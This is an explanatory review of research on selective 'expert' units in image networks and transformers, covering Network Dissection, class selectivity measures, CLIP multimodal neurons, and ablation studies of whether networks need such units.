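# Expert Neurons and Specialised Units in Transformers and Image Networks

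## What a unit is and what it means to call one specialised

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, each produced by a specific element of the network. A unit is an element whose output a researcher can record, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The usual unit is a channel in image networks and a neuron in language models. Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how each unit responds, and nobody assigns a unit a job beforehand.

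Researchers who record activations over many inputs keep finding units that respond strongly to one recognisable thing, such as birds, insults or Vietnamese text. A unit is an expert unit for a concept if its activation alone is enough to separate inputs that contain the concept from inputs that do not. A concept here is whatever a set of positive and negative examples defines, so "bird", "toxic" and "written in Chinese" all count.

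### Channels and neurons

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small filters across the picture. A filter is a block of weights, often three pixels by three, and as deep as the stack of channels in the layer below. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values under them, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function f. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For channel k at position p:

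aₖ(p) = f(wₖ · x(p) + bₖ)

Here x(p) is the patch of values under the filter and wₖ is the filter, each written out as one list. The weights stay the same at every position, so a channel that responds to a dog's snout in one corner of the picture responds to it in the others too. The result is a grid of numbers, and researchers usually take its average or maximum to get a single activation per image.

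Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Every layer adds something to that vector, and the running total is the residual stream. A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token separately. The neurons are in the MLP. If x is the vector that enters the block, the activations of all its neurons are

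h = f(Wx + b)

and the activation of neuron i is hᵢ = f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where wᵢ is row i of the matrix W. The product wᵢ · x is large when x points in much the same direction as wᵢ, so each neuron responds to a direction in the residual stream. Each neuron also has an output vector vᵢ, and the block's output is the sum

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

which the model adds back to the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the same formula without the bias, since recent models such as Llama omit it.

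The inputs that activate a neuron need not match the vector it adds when active. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the two in 12 language models. In the early-middle layers, many neurons add more of the direction they respond to. In later layers, a larger share of neurons reduce it. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the word "review" is a likely next token may make "review" less likely.

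Llama, Gemma and most other recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors instead of one. In the common SwiGLU version, with biases left out, the activation is

hᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU, gᵢ is the gate vector and uᵢ the linear input vector. When both products are large and positive, the activation is strongly positive. When the gate product is large and the other is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, accordingly treat every gated neuron as two features, one per sign. Anyone who looks only at the inputs with the highest activations sees half of what such a neuron does.

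### Why neurons and not any other coordinate

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, and one could record its 700th entry as easily as the 700th neuron. But the function f gives a reason to expect the neuron to be more specialised than the entry.

Without f, an MLP's output would be W₂W₁x. Rotating the intermediate numbers by any rotation R and undoing the rotation in the second matrix would give the same output, W₂R⁻¹RW₁x. Since this can change every intermediate number without changing the output, no single number would have a meaning of its own. With f in place, the rotation can no longer be undone this way, because f acts on each number separately. For example, the ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes on which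 f acts are therefore special, and training can favour features that line up with them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term privileged basis for a set of axes that the architecture singles out, for example by applying a function to each element separately. Channels in convolutional networks and neurons in transformer MLPs have a privileged basis, but the residual stream doesn't, because no such function is applied to it. According to the paper, a privileged basis only encourages features to line up with single neurons, and often they don't.

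In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of elements that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer neuron activations than coordinates of the MLP's output, taken after multiplication by the output vectors. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains this difference.

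Residual-stream coordinates are not wholly arbitrary, however. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues paired each residual-stream coordinate of one language model with the best-correlated coordinate of another. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and in a separate set of models it grew during training. One possible source is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. The model's own coordinates are still far from the best axes available, since a rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better.

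### Grandmother cells and concept cells

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing is older than these networks. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT. In it, a fictional surgeon cured a patient's trouble with his mother by removing the brain cells that encoded her, then turned to the cells that encoded grandmothers. Around the same time, and somewhat independently, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic units" for complex objects. Barwich counts the grandmother cell as a failed idea, although no experiment refuted it. Nobody had settled whether the cell would respond to one particular grandmother or to any, or whether it would respond only to her face or also to her voice and the smell of her house.

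The best-known evidence came later, from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate where their seizures started. Researchers showed them pictures of people, animals and buildings, about 90 in a typical session, and recorded 993 "units" (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*). In neuroscience, a unit is the signal of one cell, or of a few cells that the recording does not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing.

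One unit in a patient's hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and hardly at all for other people and objects. Researchers scored the unit using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example activates a unit more than a randomly chosen negative one. The unit scored 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. As a check, they also scored it on 99 random sets of seven pictures and got about 0.5. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

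Some of the units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded responded to two people, and they did not conclude that each person has a cell of their own. If half an hour with a few dozen pictures is enough to find something a cell responds to, the cell probably also responds to things that nobody showed. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) use the later name "concept cells" in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. They report estimates that up to a million of the region's roughly one billion cells help represent a given concept, and that each of these cells helps represent 50 to 150 concepts. They regard both figures as upper bounds.

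Artificial networks raise the same difficulty. A monosemantic unit responds to one thing, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others.

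### Three claims about one neuron

The 2005 study recorded cells without silencing any, so it could show what made a cell fire but not what the patient would have lost without it. Researchers can go further with artificial networks because they can change any unit, so it helps to separate three claims that the word "specialised" often combines. The detection claim is that a unit's activation predicts a concept. The causal claim is that changing the unit changes the related behaviour. The localisation claim is that the function is located in these particular units and not equally in others.

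Suppose a researcher is studying neuron 4,071, in the middle of a language model. She collects 1,000 sentences that mention birds and 1,000 that do not, and finds that the neuron's activation separates the two sets with an AUROC of 0.98, so the detection claim holds. Next she fixes the activation at zero and asks the model to name birds, describe them and finish sentences about nests. The answers stay the same and the probabilities barely move, so the causal claim fails for the behaviour she tested. Perhaps the neuron's output vector is very short, or points in a direction that later layers hardly use. She then finds 60 other neurons in the same layer that separate the sentences just as well, so she has no grounds for saying that the model's handling of birds is located in neuron 4,071.

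The causal claim can be true even if the localisation claim is false. Suppose instead that zeroing the neuron makes "nest" less likely after "the robin built its", but zeroing any one of the other 60 neurons has an equally large effect.

Evidence that something in an image activates a unit is easily mistaken for evidence that the unit affects the network's answer. In *LINE* (2026), a study that uses a language model to label the units of image networks, an image generator removed the volcano from a photograph and left the rest of the scene in place. The activation of a unit labelled "volcano" fell to near zero. Because the experiment changed the picture, it gives stronger evidence than a correlation would that volcanoes activate the unit. Testing whether the unit affects the network's answer requires changing the unit itself.

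### Ablation, and what to compare it with

The standard way to change a unit is ablation, which means replacing its activation with an uninformative value and running the model again to see what it does worse. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Zero is the simplest, but if a neuron's activation is never near zero in normal use, setting it to zero can put the model in a state it does not otherwise enter.

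Almost any damage to a network changes its output a little, so a drop in performance is informative only when compared with the drop from disabling an arbitrary set of units. The usual comparison is with the same number of random units from the same layers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier report that a handful of neurons track whether a model is making up its answer. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 348,160 neurons, they selected nine whose activations distinguished correct from invented answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.811, which is good evidence that these neurons can help detect invented answers. Setting the nine to zero reduced the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while setting random neurons to zero reduced it to 48.2%.

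More than half of the drop therefore came from doing damage of any kind. Cavus and colleagues say that random neurons do not reproduce the effect, but their significance test compares intervening on the nine neurons with not intervening, so the 1-point difference from random neurons is untested. They conclude more firmly that the effect is not localised. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selection.

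Units aren't necessarily specialised for a task just because zeroing them hurts performance more than zeroing random units, though this is the usual standard. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-option questions about capital cities and picked 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's margin for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made no difference. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had no effect. Those activations hardly vary between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The model's performance depended on this steady signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about particular capitals.

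### Necessary and sufficient

A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with only that set running. Ordinary ablation tests necessity. To test sufficiency, researchers ablate everything except the chosen parts and check whether the behaviour remains, as *Retrieval and competition* (2026) does for a protein model. Arora and colleagues put both tests on one scale, where 1 is the intact model's score and 0 is its score with every candidate unit ablated. With an ideal set, the model scores 1 when only that set is left running and 0 when only that set is ablated.

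A set of neurons can be useful for a task without being necessary, because other neurons may hold much of the same information. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines neurons that help to tell machine-written text from human text in BERT, an older language model. Replacing the 53 to 92 selected neurons with their averages barely hurt a classifier that used all 9,216 neurons. For text from five of the six generators, this did no more harm than replacing random sets of neurons, because thousands of other neurons held overlapping information.

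Yavuz found the same kind of redundancy inside much smaller groups. The test used two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. When Yavuz gave 12 neurons the activations they had on the one-step question, whose answer is France, the model answered "France" instead of "Paris". Random neurons never had this effect. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every one. In Qwen3-1.7B, between one and six neurons were usually enough to reverse the model's preference. Across three models, the full group reversed it in 28 cases, and in 17 of those at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone.

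## How selective units are found in image networks

The simplest way to learn what a channel responds to is to look at the pictures that activate it most and describe what they share. People can do this for a few hundred channels, but not for the many thousands in a large network, and a verbal description doesn't measure how well it fits the channel. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced these descriptions with a computed score for how well each channel matches each concept in a long list.

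### Network Dissection step by step

The method needs pictures that come with the location of each concept. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, which they named Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels are masks, which mark exactly the pixels that show the concept, although scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. For each channel, the procedure is:

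1. Run the network on every picture and record the channel's activation map, which is the grid of its activations at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture by interpolating between grid points, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and inside the concept's mask, then the pixels that are either marked or inside the mask. Add up both counts over the collection and divide the first by the second. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
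5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the channel as a detector for that concept.

Suppose birds cover 2,000 pixels in a tiny collection, and a channel reaches its threshold on 500 pixels, 300 of which show birds. The union is 500 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,200, or 0.14, and the channel counts as a bird detector. It would still count if only 100 of its 500 pixels showed birds, because the IoU would be 100/2,400, or 0.042. In that case, four fifths of the pixels it marked would show other things, and it would have marked 5% of the bird pixels.

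The cut-off has to be low because the threshold marks little of each picture. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels and the channel marks 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even if every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The counts are therefore better for comparing networks and layers than for deciding whether one channel recognises birds.

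### Detectors by layer and type

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give a breakdown for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which was trained to distinguish 205 kinds of scene. It covers the channels for which people wrote a description that other people accepted, so it reflects human judgement rather than the IoU cut-off.

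| Type of concept | conv1 (96 channels) | conv2 (256) | conv3 (384) | conv4 (384) | conv5 (256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Nearly all the channels in the first layer are selective for colours or textures, and more than half of those in the last layer are selective for objects. The automatic labels for these channels were less reliable than the human descriptions. Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the last, while a second group of raters accepted 82% and 91% of the human descriptions.

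In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a later version of the method to get purely automatic counts for VGG-16, a deeper network trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the channels matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts. The later version marks the top 1% of positions and takes its masks from a segmentation model, so its counts are not directly comparable with those from 2017.

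These networks learned to classify scenes without labels for the objects in them. Which detectors form depends on the training task. Zhou and colleagues examined a network trained to colour grey photographs and found almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as input. Retraining can also change what a unit detects. When a network trained on objects was retrained on scenes, one channel switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

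### The rotation experiment

If a layer has 256 channels, its activations at one position form a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each channel. Any other direction in that space is a weighted mixture of channels. Earlier work had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures. If that were right, being able to label a channel "lamp" would not distinguish it from a random mixture.

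In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether individual channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "channel" was a mixture of the old ones, and ran Network Dissection again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

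The rotation destroys no information, because later layers could reverse it and compute the same output. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations without being given the reverse rotation. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

So the network can be accurate without interpretable channels, yet training produces them anyway. This fits the argument about privileged bases. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the cause more directly in networks whose activation functions single out a different set of axes. After training, the activations clustered around those axes rather than around the individual neurons.

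The AlexNet result shows only that single channels are better than random directions, and other directions may be better still. Random directions are a weak baseline because a random mixture of 256 channels blends what all of them respond to, and few such blends correspond to anything nameable. Comparing channels with the best available directions is a harder test. In language models, residual-stream coordinates fall well short of the best directions, and de Varda and colleagues found the same when they matched the coordinates to recordings of human brain activity.

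### Measures that disagree

Network Dissection scores where in a picture a channel responds. The class selectivity index ignores location and compares average activations. For one unit, let μ₁ be its mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ its mean on all other images:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

When activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit with no preference, to 1, for a unit that responds to one class only. A unit whose activation averages 6 on buses and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

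An index based on mean activations can be high even when a unit misses most images of its class. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for one in ten butterfly photographs and one in 200 other photographs, and zero for the rest. Its mean activation is 1 for butterflies and 0.05 for other photographs, which gives an index of 0.90.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that real units behave much like this. They took AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and recorded some 5,200 units on the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. They then applied several measures to the same units. One unit, in a layer above the convolutions, responded most to Monarch butterflies:

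| Measure | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that are butterflies | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | Difference between class averages, as above | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Share of butterflies above the best threshold, minus the share of other images above it | 0.82 |
| Recall in the top 60 | Share of all butterflies found among those 60 images | 0.05 |

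An earlier study had called any unit with a precision above 0.75 an object detector, and this unit easily meets that standard. But the 60 images that activated it most included only 59 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs the network had classified correctly, and its activation was zero for another 72. The measures disagreed just as much across whole layers. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The strictest measure was the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image from another class does. The best unit in the network scored 8%.

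Gale and colleagues also looked at three channels with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", two from GoogLeNet and one from VGG-16. None reached a precision of 0.75. Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. By contrast, small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words had contained units that separated one letter or word perfectly from all others. The researchers suggest that holding several items in memory at once may favour such units, but note that the networks' difference in size could also explain the contrast.

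The best reply is that some of these measures penalise a unit when its class is rare. Gale and colleagues report that, for every unit they tested, at least 96% of the images above the threshold that best picked out the unit's class belonged to other classes. Monarch butterflies, for example, made up only about one photograph in 580. A unit that responded to 95% of the butterflies and just 4% of the other photographs would pick out about 1,180 butterflies and 28,800 other photographs, so 96% of its responses would be wrong.

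Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives above the threshold and the share of negatives below it, so it doesn't depend on how rare the positives are. Chance is 50%. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues applied it to unit 150 of VGG-16, which has an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. The network had been trained on scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar", with no label for airplanes. On ImageNet images, which were not in its training data, a threshold on that one unit separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

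The two sides' numbers are compatible, since both papers describe units that carry strong evidence about an object but make many mistakes when used alone. Informedness is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the airplane unit's informedness is 0.71. The best butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues found scored 0.91, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of about 95%. This comparison understates the airplane result, which comes from new images, while the butterfly unit is the best of thousands and its threshold was fitted to the same images used to score it.

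Gale and colleagues accept that the threshold for calling a unit a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. The detection claim holds if it means that the unit's activation predicts the object well above chance, but not if it means that the unit responds to nearly every instance of the object and almost nothing else. Neither paper's selectivity scores measure whether the network needs the unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) studied that question by removing units.

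### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The units described so far respond to how things look. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, has units that respond to a subject in several forms. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studies the image side of several CLIP models, mainly a convolutional network whose channels it calls neurons. One neuron responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of Spider-Man, and pictures of the written word "spider". An older network had a unit that responded to photographs of human faces, but hardly to drawings of faces or to written text.

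Goh and colleagues compare these neurons to the Halle Berry cell, and the parallel is close. To see how common such neurons are, they inspected 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6% not yet interpretable. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be between 64% and 88%.

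Goh and colleagues examined one neuron, for Donald Trump, more closely by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% related to him. This figure measures precision at a very high threshold, so it does not count the pictures of Trump that fall below it. The same kind of measure made the butterfly unit look more selective than it was. At lower levels of activation, the Trump neuron also responded to close associates such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues therefore compare neurons like this one to topics, with the named person as the strongest example, and avoid the term "grandmother neuron".

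CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Pence. The same applies to places. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, notes that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but that the researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

CLIP reads text in images, so added text can mislead it. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" several times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. They also found a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and they made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding that string to the picture. But adding text changes many activations at once, so these errors do not show that any one neuron caused them. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*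 (2023) reports a more direct test. In a transformer trained only on text but given images as input, changing the activations of neurons that respond to a concept in the image could remove that concept from the caption.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as tokens. It seems to start with simple local patterns, although nothing in its design forces it to, since its attention blocks can combine information from the whole picture in the first layer. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in four vision transformers by comparing the images that activated each unit with 20,000 common English words. Colours dominated the first layer, while objects, animals and plants dominated the last ones. Early layers generally had fewer than 100 distinct labels and late layers about twice as many,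 largely because early units duplicate one another. For example, 19 units in the first layer of one model were labelled "green".

These units are the 768 outputs of each MLP block, not the neurons inside it. Like the residual stream, these outputs have no privileged basis.

Much recent work replaces units with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters who did not know which was which found SAE features more interpretable than "raw neurons" in every layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores units by how similar their activating images are to one another. In a transformer version of CLIP, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best SAE features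 scored between 0.57 and 1.00.

But the second study took its original units from the residual stream and the model's final output. The first trained its SAEs on the residual stream, so its raw neurons are probably coordinates of that stream too. The similarity score also disadvantages such coordinates, because it rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest. If a coordinate is positive and negative about equally often, an ordinary image lands near the middle of the scale and counts substantially towards the score, which ends up close to the average similarity of unrelated pictures. Both studies give good reasons to prefer SAE features to residual-stream coordinates, but they are weak evidence about MLP neurons.

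*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) traced how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later attention blocks. Each neuron had a significant effect for fewer than 2% of images, but those images often had little in common, and one neuron could correspond to both ships and cars. By this measure, a neuron can be highly selective and still polysemantic.

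The newest work distinguishes the kinds of unit more carefully. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) base their main results on SAE features, with residual-stream coordinates as a baseline, and use MLP neurons only to track how selectivity develops during training. They showed vision transformers striped patterns at 36 angles and looked for units that prefer one angle, as many cells in the brain's first visual area do. To test against chance, they shuffled the angle labels and counted a unit as selective only if its preference was stronger than at least 95% of the shuffled results. Early and middle layers had the most selective units, and the training objective affected the pattern more than model size did.

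Other recent studies don't use neurons as their unit of analysis. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), for example, describes vision transformers through learned concepts and the connections between them, though people still have to inspect each concept to say what it means. For MLP neurons in vision transformers, the most informative next test would be the one from 2017. This would involve rotating the neurons' activations, counting how many concepts lose their detector, and comparing the original neurons with both the best directions and random ones.

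## Whether image networks need their selective units

In 2018, two groups switched off single units in image classifiers and reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether the selective ones matter. Their experiments were nearly the same, but one group measured the damage only across all classes together, while the other also measured it for each class.

### Damage to overall accuracy

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared each unit's class selectivity index with how much the network's loss on test images increased when they set that unit to zero. The loss is the error score that training minimises. Their three networks were a small fully connected one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on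 ImageNet.

Selective units were little or no more important than other units in three image networks. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from zeroing it was only 0.095, and zeroing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In ResNet-50, selective channels mattered no more than unselective ones.

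Depth alone could produce part of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance. Selectivity increased from early to late layers, while ablation did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Pooling the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. These results are good evidence that class selectivity does not predict a unit's overall importance, but weaker evidence that selective units matter less than others.

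Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units may mislead. They based this partly on networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. The channels in these networks were less selective, and the networks lost less accuracy as more channels were removed than networks trained without it. But batch normalisation changes much else about training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of selectivity. Morcos and colleagues also note that they measured selectivity for whole classes and not for features, such as wheels or fur, that several classes share.

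### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. One of their examples is a channel that responds to beds, in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

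Removing any one of more than half of the channels in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes after the fact will turn up some loss by chance, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed random directions as a baseline. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotated back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a channel.

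They also tested whether a simple classifier could predict which class would be harmed most by removing a channel, given the channel's selectivity for every class. On new networks, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Selectivity is therefore informative about what a channel is for, although most of the predictions were wrong.

These findings are consistent with the 2018 correlations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found that removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, although it did more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class. Their results do undermine the suggestion that selective units are a poor guide to how a network works.

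Losses in some classes can also be offset by gains in others. In an audio model studied in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), ablating 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than ablating random neurons did, but accuracy on country and pop went up.

### Removing the units for one scene

Bau and colleagues extended the test from single channels to small groups in their 2020 paper. They took the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and asked how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, in a balanced test where chance is 50%. For each scene they ranked the channels by how much removing each one hurt on training images. They then removed groups of channels and measured accuracy on new images, so the ranking could not benefit from chance patterns in the test set. For ski resorts, the results were:

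| Channels left on | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

So the 20 channels were close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts, as long as the earlier layers were intact. Results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a scene lowered accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

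The four most important channels for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose these channels for their effect and only afterwards looked at what they respond to. The experiment therefore shows that the network relies mostly on a few channels to recognise a scene, and that people can often tell what those channels detect. Because the channels were not chosen for having recognisable concepts, the experiment leaves open whether every channel that has one is important.

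Channels that were important for many scenes matched concepts better than channels that were important for one scene or none. This helps explain why the class selectivity index predicts so little. A channel that detects snow can contribute to several snowy scenes, and because it responds to all of them, it is only modestly selective for any one.

### Switching objects on and off in a generator

The same paper reports a more direct test, which first identified what units respond to and then changed those units. It used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The units in the image-producing network activate before the image exists, so a unit whose activation coincides with trees is not detecting them in an input, but may be helping to draw them.

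Bau and colleagues took a GAN trained on pictures of churches and found the 20 units in one layer whose active regions best matched the trees in the generated images. Setting these units to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Since almost half of the tree pixels remained, other units must also help produce trees.

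Next, they forced 20 door units to a high activation at chosen positions. This usually added a door when the position was on a building, and the door's size and style suited its surroundings. It almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. These units therefore do cause doors to appear, but their effect depends on the rest of the network.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show that a trained network relies on a unit, but not that the network had to learn it. During training, the later layers adjust to whatever the earlier ones provide. If one channel carries most of the information about beds, the later layers come to depend on that channel, and removing it will reduce accuracy. A network that had spread the same information over 30 channels might have been just as accurate. Ablation can also miss an important property when several units share it.

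Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − αS

The first part is the standard classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. S is the network's average selectivity:

S = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U_l) Σ_u SI_u

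Here SI_u is the class selectivity index of unit u, U_l is the number of units in layer l, and L is the number of layers. Averaging within each layer before averaging across layers keeps wide layers from dominating the result. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. The average excludes the output layer because it has to be selective for classes.

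Three kinds of network kept most or all of their accuracy when their units were much less selective. The table includes Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and data | Usual selectivity | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
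| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG-16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG-16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three, even at the weakest setting tested. With α = 5, ResNet18 fell to about 25%.

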